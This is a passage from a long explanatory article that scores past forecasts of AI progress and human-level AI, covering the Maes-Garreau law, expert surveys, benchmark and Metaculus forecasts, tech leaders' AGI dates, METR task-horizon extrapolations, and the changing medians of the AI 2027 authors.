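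Maes didn't keep her data, so nobody can check the result. Kelly gathered predictions of the singularity and found that about half fell within the predictor's lifetime, assuming each predictor lived to 100. That is a much weaker pattern than Maes reported. Under that assumption, a young predictor could name almost any date this century and still fit the pattern.

Armstrong and Sotala tested the law on 55 predictions of human-level AI. Only 12 of them (22 per cent) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. An earlier round, which assumed that most people live to 80, had found 6 out of 37. The individual gaps, which Sotala listed in a comment on *AI timeline predictions*, ran from 41 years before the expected death to more than 50 years after it. Seven predictions fell between 6 and 16 years before the expected death, one more than in the equally wide period around it. There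 is no sign of the peak that the law predicts.

If the law held, a 30-year-old would tend to predict AI in about 50 years and a 70-year-old in about 10. But in AI Impacts' set, the correlation between age and lead time is practically zero (−0.017).

AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* suggests that the law might still hold for mind uploading or the singularity, since either might save a person from death, while human-level AI would not do so directly. This is possible, but the distinction matters little for the people Maes had in mind, who, according to Kelly, expected the first superhuman AI to work out almost immediately how to copy a human mind. If wishful thinking about death strongly affected their dates for uploading, it should have affected their dates for AI too.

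### Whose predictions are these?

Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 predictions in the cleaned set, about 70 per cent, came from three sources. Five were by the earliest AI scientists. Another 18 came from a close circle of futurists who, from the 1990s, discussed the singularity on mailing lists such as Extropy Chat and SL4 or corresponded with people who did. The remaining 23 came from Kruel's interviews, whose subjects included the mathematician Timothy Gowers and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind.

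People working with MIRI assembled the collection. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of those futurists, had co-founded MIRI, which also created LessWrong, the website that published most of the interviews. The compilers naturally gathered the predictions that were easiest for them to find. Muehlhauser thought that researchers with contacts in machine learning might have collected a quite different set, and he found several suitable predictions missing from the collection. He advised against drawing strong conclusions from any pattern in it.

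"Always" is the least supported part of the saying, because the collection has only three predictions from the years between 1971 and 1992 and ends before deep learning changed many people's minds. The collection supports a narrower claim, that AGI researchers and futurists who volunteered dates, most of them between the 1990s and 2012, often chose one about two decades away.

Lead times have since shortened considerably. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that the median forecast for AGI on Metaculus was 50 years away in 2020. By February 2026 the median was 2033, seven years away, even though it had moved two years later over the previous year. The lead time must have passed through twenty years as it fell, and anyone who checked then could have taken it for the old habit of predicting human-level AI twenty years ahead.

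Even a lead time that never changed would not prove that a forecaster was careless or evasive. Someone who gives AI a steady 3.4 per cent chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't yet arrived will always have a median date twenty years away. AI Impacts notes more generally that some reasonable beliefs look the same after time has passed. Holding such a belief for decades is harder to defend, because it means that nothing learned about AI in that time has made its arrival seem nearer or further off.

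Some of the "twenty years" predictions cannot be judged yet. Anyone who told Kruel in 2011 or 2012 that human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away was predicting a date between 2027 and 2037.

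## How accurate were the forecasts of steps along the way?

Someone who predicted in 2012 that human-level AI would arrive in 2035 still doesn't know whether they were right, but forecasts of smaller steps can be checked much sooner. Researchers have predicted when AI would be able to do tasks such as folding laundry and writing a school essay, and forecasters in tournaments have predicted how well AI would do on particular tests a year or two later. On language and mathematics, most of the large errors were underestimates of how fast AI would improve. Forecasters were too optimistic about other things, including computer games, laundry and the growth of computing hardware.

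### The tasks in the AI Impacts surveys

In 2016 AI Impacts asked researchers about HLMI and about when each of 32 narrow tasks would be "feasible". Grace and colleagues define this to mean that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do the task within a year if it chose to. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander compared the median dates with what AI had achieved by 2023, using his own judgement and the rulings of three judges. The table shows about half of the tasks.

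| Task | Date given in 2016 | Date given in 2022 | Achieved, as judged in 2023 | Error in the 2016 date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Software** | | | | |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 | None |
| Write simple Python code | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 | 5 years too late |
| Answer simple factual questions using the web | 2021 | 2026–27 | 2022 | 1 year too early |
| Answer open-ended factual questions using the web | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 | 4 years too late |
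| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 | 4 years too late |
| Write a good school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 | None |
| Handle telephone banking | 2022 | 2027 | No | At least 1 year too early |
| Beat the best StarCraft players | 2020 | 2025 | No | At least 3 years too early |
| Beat the best *Angry Birds* players | 2020 | 2024 | No | At least 3 years too early |
| Beat the best Go players after as few games as they have played | 2024–25 | 2032 | No | Not yet due in 2023 |
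| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | No | Not yet due in 2023 |
| **Physical** | | | | |
| Fold laundry | 2021–22 | 2027 | No | At least 1 year too early |
| Assemble any Lego set | 2026 | 2027 | No | Not yet due in 2023 |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km | 2026 | 2032 | No | Not yet due in 2023 |

The Go task that respondents forecast is harder than it sounds because the program must win after playing only about 50,000 games, roughly as many as a top professional plays in a lifetime. DeepMind's AlphaGo had probably played about a hundred million games against itself.

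On the full list, AI achieved six tasks four or five years earlier than forecast in 2016, and five within about a year of the forecast date. For another six, the forecast date had arrived but AI had not achieved the task. Alexander concluded that the researchers had no consistent bias towards optimism or pessimism.

The errors differ by type of task, however. Planned Obsolescence, a blog by Ajeya Cotra, points out that language and programming advanced faster than the 2016 respondents expected, and games and robotics more slowly. The evidence on games is weaker than it looks because the respondents were predicting when a laboratory *could* do each task, and a laboratory might be able to build an *Angry Birds* champion but choose not to. The evidence on robots is weaker still because only three of the 32 tasks were physical, and only one of those, laundry, had a predicted date of 2023 or earlier.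 Alexander also describes the laundry task as folding "as well as the best humans", whereas the respondents were asked about a machine as good and as fast as the median clothing-shop employee.

Levermore (2023) scored the same forecasts in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. He used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and answering 50 per cent every time gives 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have scored 0.26 if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything to happen 1.5 times as fast. They therefore had the overall pace about right, but did only a little better than if they had always answered 50 per cent. Levermore warned that his verdicts were somewhat subjective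 and that accuracy over a few years may not predict accuracy over decades.

AI Impacts repeated the questions in the summer of 2022, and this time the respondents did badly. Alexander marked only nine of the tasks as achieved by 2023. He left out two that he had counted for the 2016 survey, transcribing speech and making a 3D model from a video, and did not explain why. AI achieved all nine earlier than respondents had predicted, and for eight of them respondents had put the chance of it happening so soon below 10 per cent. AI had already done some of the tasks when they answered. A program called Pluribus beat leading poker players in 2019, yet the median respondent expected this to happen in 2027.

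Perhaps respondents assumed that nothing on the list could have happened already. But ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey closed, was the first to achieve five of the nine, and respondents had thought those five were four to ten years away.

Alexander suspects that people choose a number of years to express how hard a task sounds. The dates fit this well, since 15 of the 32 median answers in 2016 were exactly ten years away, and 16 in 2022 were exactly five years away. Someone who always says "five years" for a moderately hard task will be right only if AI happens to take about that long, so the good result in 2016 may be largely luck. The 2022 respondents also predicted the order of the tasks poorly, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order they expected and the order in which AI achieved them.

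Between 2016 and 2022 the typical forecast date for a task moved three years later. It would have moved six years if respondents had kept saying the task was the same number of years away. In 2023 Grace and colleagues still found later dates than in 2016 for 15 of the 18 tasks they compared. But in the 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress*, researchers expected many milestones sooner than the 2016 respondents had. It's hard to see what researchers could have learned about AI after 2019 that would justify moving so many dates later.

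### Scores on standard tests

Judges have less to decide when a forecast is about a benchmark, which is a fixed set of problems with a clear way of marking the answers. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which superforecasters on the site Hypermind predicted scores for June 2022 on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. MATH contains problems from American school mathematics competitions, and MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on many academic and professional subjects. The table shows the superforecasters' predictions alongside those that 421 people made for the end of 2025 in a survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress.

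| Test | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Forecasts from 2021 for June 2022** | | | |
| MATH | About 7% | 13% | 50% |
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |
| **Forecasts for the end of 2025** | | | |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer-security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
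| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering, human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The 2021 forecasters expected MATH scores to rise by about six percentage points, but the scores rose by about 43. The forecasters had considered anything above 20 per cent extremely unlikely. According to Planned Obsolescence, Steinhardt expected even slower progress than they did, although he thought he was more optimistic than most of his colleagues. The researchers who created the test had also expected slow progress, because scores had barely improved as models got bigger. They thought substantial progress would take better algorithms as well as more computation.

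Steinhardt learned from the mistake. In his next forecasts, for July 2023, he gave probabilities for a full range of possible scores. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his range and the MMLU result at the 66th, both close to the middle.

Superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, continued to underestimate progress. Their median forecast for when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils, was 2035, while the median among the tournament's experts was 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

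Participants in the tournament exchanged arguments and could then revise their forecasts. This made the experts less accurate on the cost of the largest training run in 2030. A reader of the Planned Obsolescence post noted that the experts' initial forecast was much higher than the superforecasters', which was far too low, and that the experts lowered theirs after the discussion.

Forecasts for 2025 were much more accurate. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and found that the median forecast was close to the actual result on every test except Cybench. On Cybench, some participants hadn't extended the existing trend, and others expected companies not to publish high scores because strong hacking skills would attract scrutiny.

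Some participants had the advantage of answering after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. Epoch AI's table shows that on the FrontierMath question, people who answered before the announcement were about 30 per cent too low, and those who answered afterwards were about 10 per cent too high. The almost perfect median of 40 per cent therefore partly reflects two errors that cancelled out.

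The forecasters also judged their own uncertainty reasonably well. Some gave a range that they thought had an 80 per cent chance of containing the result. Depending on the test, 70 to 87 per cent of these ranges did contain it.

The largest errors may turn out to be about mathematical research. The 2016 respondents expected AI to prove publishable theorems in 2066. According to an early version of the paper by Grace and colleagues, respondents in 2023 still thought this was 22 years away, and expected AI to solve a famous unsolved problem in 27 years, in about 2050. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer she thought she had been wrong, although Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) explains that the case was more ambiguous than she had first assumed.

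The proof of the Riemann hypothesis announced in November is much stronger evidence if it is correct, but it still would not quite meet the survey's definitions. The milestone for proving theorems requires AI to routinely choose what to prove and then prove it by itself, and the milestone for solving a famous problem requires it to work without further human input. Claude worked with a mathematician. Even so, the forecasts of 2050 and 2066 now look decades too late.

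### Hardware, money and public opinion

In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned a forecasting tournament from Metaculus that covered more than test scores. It offered prize money and had 111 questions, due to be resolved between six months and more than six years later. By June 2023, 69 had a clear answer. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) looked at where each answer fell in the range that the forecasters had jointly predicted. If forecasters have no bias, the answers should be spread evenly across that range.

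Across all the questions they were, but only because opposite errors offset each other:

| Subject | How forecasters erred |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Expected too little progress |
| Computing hardware, such as the total power of the top 500 supercomputers | Expected too much |
| Number of new papers in particular areas of AI | Expected too many |
| Economic indicators, such as the value of technology companies | Expected slightly too much, but possibly by chance |

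This suggests that AI was improving quickly on tests but having little effect elsewhere. Prieto thought so too, but doubted that some of the measures had much to do with AI. Most of the top supercomputers run numerical simulations, and some have no graphics processors, the chips that AI developers rely on. The number of papers that appear in six months may depend mostly on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also came due before ChatGPT was released or soon after.

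The Metaculus forecasters were not especially accurate. About 70 per cent of their predictions were better than treating every value in the allowed range as equally likely. But on a scale where knowing nothing scores 0, they averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all questions of this type on the site. They did no worse on questions roughly two years ahead than on those less than a year ahead. This is encouraging, but most predictions of human-level AI are made much further ahead than two years.

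Yes-or-no questions on Metaculus show a smaller gap. Alexander cites an analysis by the forecaster Vasco Grilo of 1,373 of them, 56 about AI. Grilo compared the site's forecasts with a rule based only on how often an event has happened before. The forecasts beat the rule by 0.88 points on AI questions and by 1.25 on questions in general. AI may be harder to predict, or Metaculus may have picked harder questions about it. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, also makes predictions for the coming year. By its own grading, 33 of its 69 settled predictions were right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong.

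By 2025 the largest error was in forecasting revenue. The AI Digest participants expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue (the latest rate of sales scaled up to a full year) of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. The survey form had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Even tripling the true figure, at the top of the growth rates many of them assumed, would have produced a forecast of only $19.2 billion. Only 58 per cent of the ranges they considered 80 per cent likely to contain the result did so.

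But they overestimated public concern. They expected 2 per cent of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6 per cent did. Some had thought job losses and safety fears would make the public much more worried.

Participants also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave 60 per cent for computer security, 65 per cent for the ability to act autonomously, and 30 per cent for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Epoch AI counts the last forecast as an underestimate and attributes it mainly to forecasters not expecting models to be much use to people with only basic training. But events with a 30 per cent chance happen fairly often, so this is weak evidence of bias. Together, the three forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26,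 about the same as giving each event a 50 per cent chance. They also depended on OpenAI's ratings of its own models, which don't directly measure harm.

Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that models become more impressive at the pace predicted by people with early AGI dates, but more useful at the pace predicted by people with late dates. The survey supports the first part of this view. Revenue grew faster than even the survey's unusually optimistic respondents expected, which is evidence against the second part.

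### The forecasts for 2026

One of the short-range forecasts by the Forecasting Research Institute's panel has now been tested. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's members as much-cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy experts. In April 2026 the institute asked them, along with superforecasters and members of the public, about the task horizon. This is a measure by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, of the longest software tasks a model can complete with a given success rate. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person.

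The longest horizon at an 80 per cent success rate was 1.5 hours when the survey began on 20 April. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. That was 18 minutes below the experts' median, and the Forecasting Research Institute notes that their forecast was nearly met with more than seven months to go.

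The experts had expected the horizon to slightly more than double in eight months, but METR's published figure doubled in under three weeks. Part of that speed is due to timing, because the figure changes only when METR tests a new model. But Cotra, who came third of the 421 people in the survey about 2025, also underestimated the growth. In January she expected the horizon at a 50 per cent success rate to rise from just under five hours to 24 hours by the end of 2026. Planned Obsolescence reports that this already seemed clearly too low by early March.

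### Do the surprises help to date human-level AI?

Participants who expected HLMI by 2030 were no better at predicting 2025 than those who expected it later, although they should have been if their early dates came from a better understanding of AI. In Epoch AI's comparison, the first group averaged −0.014 on the five benchmarks and the second averaged +0.059, on a scale where individuals ranged from about −6 to 2. A difference that small would often arise by chance (p = 0.39).

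People who predicted early dates generally expected higher test scores than people who predicted late ones, but a late date doesn't have to come from expecting low scores. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, has argued that AGI is several decades away. He differs from Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, largely over how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards AGI, so the two could predict the same score for next year and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive.

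The comparison also leaves out most sceptics. Half the participants expected HLMI by 2030 and 90 per cent by 2040, so most of the "late" group expected it in the 2030s. We can infer little from the result about people who expect HLMI in 2060 or later.

Sceptics can also object that forecasters who were surprised by benchmark scores may have understood AI well but misjudged the tests. When people choose a benchmark to represent some kind of work, they may overestimate how much of that work it covers. GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent on MMLU, close to the 89.8 per cent that counts as expert level, but only 27 per cent on Hendrycks's measure of AGI. By the end of 2025 a model had beaten the human experts' baseline on RE-Bench, but its tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many jobs going on at once. On FrontierMath, a model can sometimes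 guess the right answer from an informal argument without being able to prove it.

The objection applies to many benchmarks, but it can't explain all the surprises. Revenue came from customers paying for what the systems could do for them, not from test scores. In mathematics, proving new theorems is the work itself rather than a stand-in for it. Neither the revenue nor the proofs show that machines are close to doing every task. A company can sell a great deal of software that does only some tasks, and mathematics has unusually clear standards of success.

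How far a surprising result should move a forecaster's date depends on how likely that result would have been if human-level AI were still far away. Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 30 per cent chance of arriving within 15 years, and then AI does far better on a test than expected. If this result is twice as likely when human-level AI is that close as when it isn't, the probability should rise to 46 per cent. If the test was just easier than it looked, the result is equally likely either way, and the probability should stay at 30 per cent.

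## How have the near-term dates of recent years fared, and those of the sceptics?

Several well-known people have predicted dates between 2025 and 2030 for human-level AI. Most of the few dates that have passed were wrong, and most of the rest cannot yet be judged. Sceptics have predicted progress well in robots and self-driving cars, but badly in Go and mathematics.

### Shane Legg's 2028

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, has kept nearly the same date since about 2000. In his 2009 blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he wrote that for ten years he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025. When he then worked out his beliefs more carefully, 2025 was still the most likely year, but the chance he gave to the 2030s raised the average to 2028. His 90 per cent range ran from 2018 to 2036.

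People now usually quote Legg as giving AGI a 50 per cent chance by 2028. In his 2009 post, 2028 was the mean of his estimate. With a long tail of late dates, the median normally falls between the most likely year and the mean, so his median was probably 2026 or 2027. He did give 2028 as his 50 per cent date in a 2011 interview, with 2018 for 10 per cent and 2050 for 90 per cent. That spread is much wider than in 2009, when he gave only about a 10 per cent chance to everything outside 2018 to 2036. Carl Shulman, a reader of the 2009 post, had asked him how he could be so sure when other well-informed people disagreed. Legg replied that the few people he had asked gave similar dates, but conceded that he had quite likely picked a biased sample.

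Legg's reasoning has aged well. He thought that computing power would soon stop being the obstacle, and guessed that within ten years machine-learning methods such as deep belief networks could do the job of the brain's cortex. This is closer to what happened than Kurzweil's plan to reverse-engineer the brain. Legg also expected supercomputers to reach 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second by 2020, and the American machine Frontier reached that speed in 2022.

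Shane Legg now defines his target more precisely. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he gives even odds that "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, will exist by 2028. To qualify, a system would have to pass a broad set of tests, and then teams with complete access to it would have to search for months without finding a weak point. "Full" AGI, which could also develop new scientific theories or compose symphonies, would follow three to six years later.

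In 2009 Legg predicted that sceptics would deny AGI when it came. In September 2026 he himself said it was premature to claim that AGI had arrived, but was still "comfortable" with a 50 per cent chance of it by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. Inc. Russia reports that he raised this to 65 per cent after November's results in mathematics and physics. His prediction is still open.

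### What the heads of AI companies said

jessicata, a user of LessWrong who collects predictions about AI every year and scores the old ones, recorded many of the statements in this table.

| Who and when | Statement | Deadline | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk (xAI), March 2024 | AI "will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Expired and false |
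| Musk, 2025 | Superintelligence this year or "next year for sure" | End of 2026 | Almost due; Musk says it has arrived |
| Musk, September 2026 | AI better than people in every field by the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest | End of 2028 | Open |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), March 2025 | AI writing 90 per cent of code in three to six months | September 2025 | Expired and false |
| Amodei, January 2025 | AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks", quite likely in two to three years | January 2028 | Open |
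| Sam Altman (OpenAI), January 2025 | AGI "will probably get developed during this president's term" | January 2029 | Open |
| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), early 2025 | AI that invents its own scientific hypotheses, "probably like 3-5 years away" | Early 2030 | Open |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI in two to three years | 2029 | Open |

Musk's predicted date has moved later by about a year each year. Inquirer.net's *Elon Musk: AI will be smarter than humans in 2025* (2024) quotes the March post in the table, in which he also gave 2029 as the date for AI smarter than all humans combined. Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, reported an April 2024 interview with Musk as a forecast for the end of 2025. Musk had introduced the forecast as "my guess". Tangermann's *Smarter Than Elon* quotes him as also saying "probably next year, within two years"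 in that interview, which allowed him until April 2026. According to Quartz, he said AI that could outdo all of humanity working together with computers was "probably five years away".

The prediction fails even under the looser wording, since April 2026 has also passed. A month after the interview, Musk was asked how long it would be until AGI and answered "Next year". Gizmodo (2025) reports that by late 2025 he was saying xAI might reach AGI within a couple of years, perhaps in 2026. Two months after making the September 2026 forecast, which Jin (2026) reports in *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года*, Musk announced that superintelligence was already here. El Cronista notes that he didn't say which model he meant. In 2025 he had defined superintelligence as "smarter than any human at anything", and no existing system meets that definition.

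Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. jessicata judged his prediction false in any sense that matters, noting that a script can produce endless useless lines. Readers argued over whether he meant lines of code or useful work, and one who thought he was probably wrong added that the true figure might still be pretty high. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude had written over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. If the figure was still below 90 per cent, his prediction had not come true even at his own company after 14 months. In 2023 Amodei had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that within two or three years a model might seem like a generally well-educated person in a conversation of an hour or so. That is a much easier target than "almost all tasks", and today's models arguably meet it.

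AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records a miss for Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. But in a January 2025 blog post, Altman wrote only that "we may see the first AI agents" do so that year and materially change what companies produce, so the grade is harsher than his wording supports.

Hassabis's estimates have moved both later and earlier. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* describes them as increasingly aggressive: five to ten years in December 2025, about 2030 in May 2026, and 2028 or 2029 in October. But in early 2025 he had already said three to five years, and for a demanding target, such as coming up with a new Riemann hypothesis or working out relativity from what Einstein knew. He also told interviewers that some of his urgent language was meant to make governments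 and economists take AI more seriously, which is a reason to treat his latest date as partly a message to them.

New dates keep appearing. The *State of AI Report* of October 2026 ends its list of predictions for the next 12 months with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the prediction comes without a definition, so nobody can say in advance what would settle it. It is too vague to judge by the rules used here. Mint's *5 bold predictions on AI, gold prices, Anthropic, Nvidia and real estate* reports that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment fund, expects AGI in about 2027 or 2028.

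### Were the optimists too optimistic?

People who have scored recent predictions disagree about whether forecasters expected too much or too little from AI. jessicata found that predictions about 2025 mostly overestimated AI. AI Forecast Ledger had settled five forecasts by September 2026 and counted only one as correct, which was about a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and concluded that nearly everyone had expected too little. He thinks only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly. He suggests that what they said would happen in six months has tended to take six to 18 months.

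Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of predictions. AI Forecast Ledger looks for the "loudest" ones, and jessicata acknowledges that people who make striking short-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive AI. Todd relied largely on numerical forecasts by panels, whose members have to give an answer even if it is unremarkable.

Aidan McLau, an AI developer, gave a 60 per cent chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. There are seven of these problems, each with a million-dollar prize, and no model solved one that year. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids, and the proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November. McLau was wrong, but a forecast of "never" or "not for decades" would have been much further out.

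Todd's rule is useful for single achievements such as this. It hasn't been tested much on AGI itself, because hardly any of the company heads' AGI dates have passed.

### Extending METR's task horizon

The newest way to get a date is to extrapolate the trend in task horizons. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, has each AI model attempt them many times, and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The model's 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50 per cent success rate. The horizons of successive leading models have risen roughly exponentially with release date.

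A forecaster can then do the same calculation as Moravec, with a task length in place of the brain's computing power. At the start of 2026 the longest 50 per cent horizon was about five hours. A working month is about 160 hours, which is 32 times as long, or five doublings. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, compared with about seven months from 2019 to 2025. Later estimates by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Anthropic were about four months.

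| Doubling time | Time for five doublings | Month-long tasks by |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 15 months | April 2027 |
| 4 months | 20 months | September 2027 |
| 7 months | 35 months | December 2028 |

In 2025 METR wrote that if the six-year trend continued, AI would be able to carry out month-long projects by the end of the decade. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected the length of tasks AI could complete to double about every 170 days, reaching two weeks around the start of 2028. Both forecasts now look slow compared with later measurements.

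An error in the starting level hardly changes the dates in the table. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. This is about a third of a doubling and delays the dates by one to two months, whereas the choice of doubling time shifts them by up to 20 months.

The required success rate also matters a great deal. Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher, predicted in 2025 that models would be able to work unaided for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. METR put the preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 16 hours or more at a 50 per cent success rate but only 3 hours 6 minutes at 80 per cent, so he would be right only at the lower rate. From the 80 per cent figure in May 2026, month-long tasks are 5.7 doublings away, and the three dates become October 2027, April 2028 and September 2029. An employer who needed a 99 per cent success rate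 would have to wait even longer, and METR doesn't have enough tasks to measure that reliably.

Long tasks are also expensive to create and time, so METR has few of them, and a handful of successes or failures can change a strong model's measured horizon a lot. METR regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. Until it has longer ones, nobody can check whether the trend holds between 16 hours and a 160-hour target.

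A correct date for month-long software tasks would still not be a date for human-level AI, because METR's tasks have clear instructions and a definite result, which most month-long jobs lack. Patel's proposed test, having an AI do his small business's taxes from start to finish, is closer to ordinary office work. The AI would have to find receipts on different websites, email people for missing invoices and file the return, as well as a competent manager could in a week. His median date for this is 2028, even though the task is only a quarter as long as a working month.

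### *AI 2027* and its authors' changing dates

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander and two colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario that describes month by month how AI might take over AI research. In the scenario, a company builds a "superhuman coder" in March 2027, which can do any programming task that its best engineer can, but faster and more cheaply. Superintelligence follows by the end of the year.

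Kokotajlo had written a similar scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes it as a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the four years that followed. Alexander, who wrote that, is not a neutral judge, but the earlier scenario is one reason people took AI 2027 seriously.

Many readers took the title as the date by which the authors expected AGI. 2027 was only the single year they thought most likely. Their medians were later, as AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains in a history of what Kokotajlo and Lifland had said:

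| When | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | Not known |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Not known |
| November 2020 | 2030 | Not known |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo's early figures are rough. The project guessed his 2070 median from a 2018 forecast, in which he put a 30 per cent chance on human-level machines by 2040. The 2030 date he gave in November 2020 was for a "point of no return", which could come before AGI. He therefore brought his dates forward a great deal before ChatGPT existed, but the exact size of the change is uncertain.

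Lifland initially made his forecast later to correct for what he assumed was a bias towards early dates among people who work on AI safety. He moved his median from 2060 to 2050 after he and other forecasters badly underestimated the scores on MATH and MMLU. By January 2024 his median was 2038. The gap between the two men's dates shrank from 31 years in 2021 to about four at the start of 2026.

Both have also moved later since early 2025. Kokotajlo said his main reason was an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gaps between doing well on benchmarks and doing real work, and that slowing gains from training on more text had probably influenced him too. Several newspapers reported these changes by comparing the old most likely year, 2027, with the date that the AI Futures Project's new model gave when every input was set to its median value. The project is right to call this a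 mistake, since the two figures measure different things. But Kokotajlo's median did move about two and a half years later in the nine months after publication.

The forecasts then changed direction again. The AI Futures Project wrote in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Lee gives Kokotajlo's date in that update as 2028, but that date is for an AI that can replace the programmers in an AI company, which should come before AGI.

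The *AI 2027* team put progress in 2025 at about 65 per cent of the scenario's speed, and later at about 75 per cent. Todd cites the team's more recent range of 70 to 90 per cent and calls *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. The scenario allows 23 months from publication to the superhuman coder. At 65 per cent of that speed, the coder would arrive in March 2028, at 75 per cent in November 2027, and at 90 per cent in about the middle of 2027.

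Revenue has grown faster than in the scenario, which had the leading AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year by September 2026. Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion a year. But most of the scenario's dramatic events happen after AI begins to speed up AI research, and nobody has been able to test that part yet. The prediction of a superhuman coder has not been resolved either.

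### The dates on Metaculus

Forecasts on Metaculus have followed a similar path. The site's median date for AGI was about 2070 in 2020, 2031 in early 2025, 2033 in February 2026 and October 2032 on 26 July 2026. The median moved more than a year later between early 2025 and mid-2026, while benchmark scores were rising faster than most panels had predicted.

The definition may be part of the explanation. To count, a system has to pass a two-hour Turing test with expert judges, do well on tests of knowledge and programming, and assemble a model car from its instructions. Progress in language and mathematics does little to help a system assemble the car. Metaculus also asks about "weakly general" AI, which requires no such physical task, and the median forecast for that question was August 2028, four years earlier.

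The July figures predate GPT-6 Astra and the autumn proofs. They are also not independent of the dates above, because Metaculus forecasters read *AI 2027* and follow the same news as its authors.

### Rodney Brooks's list

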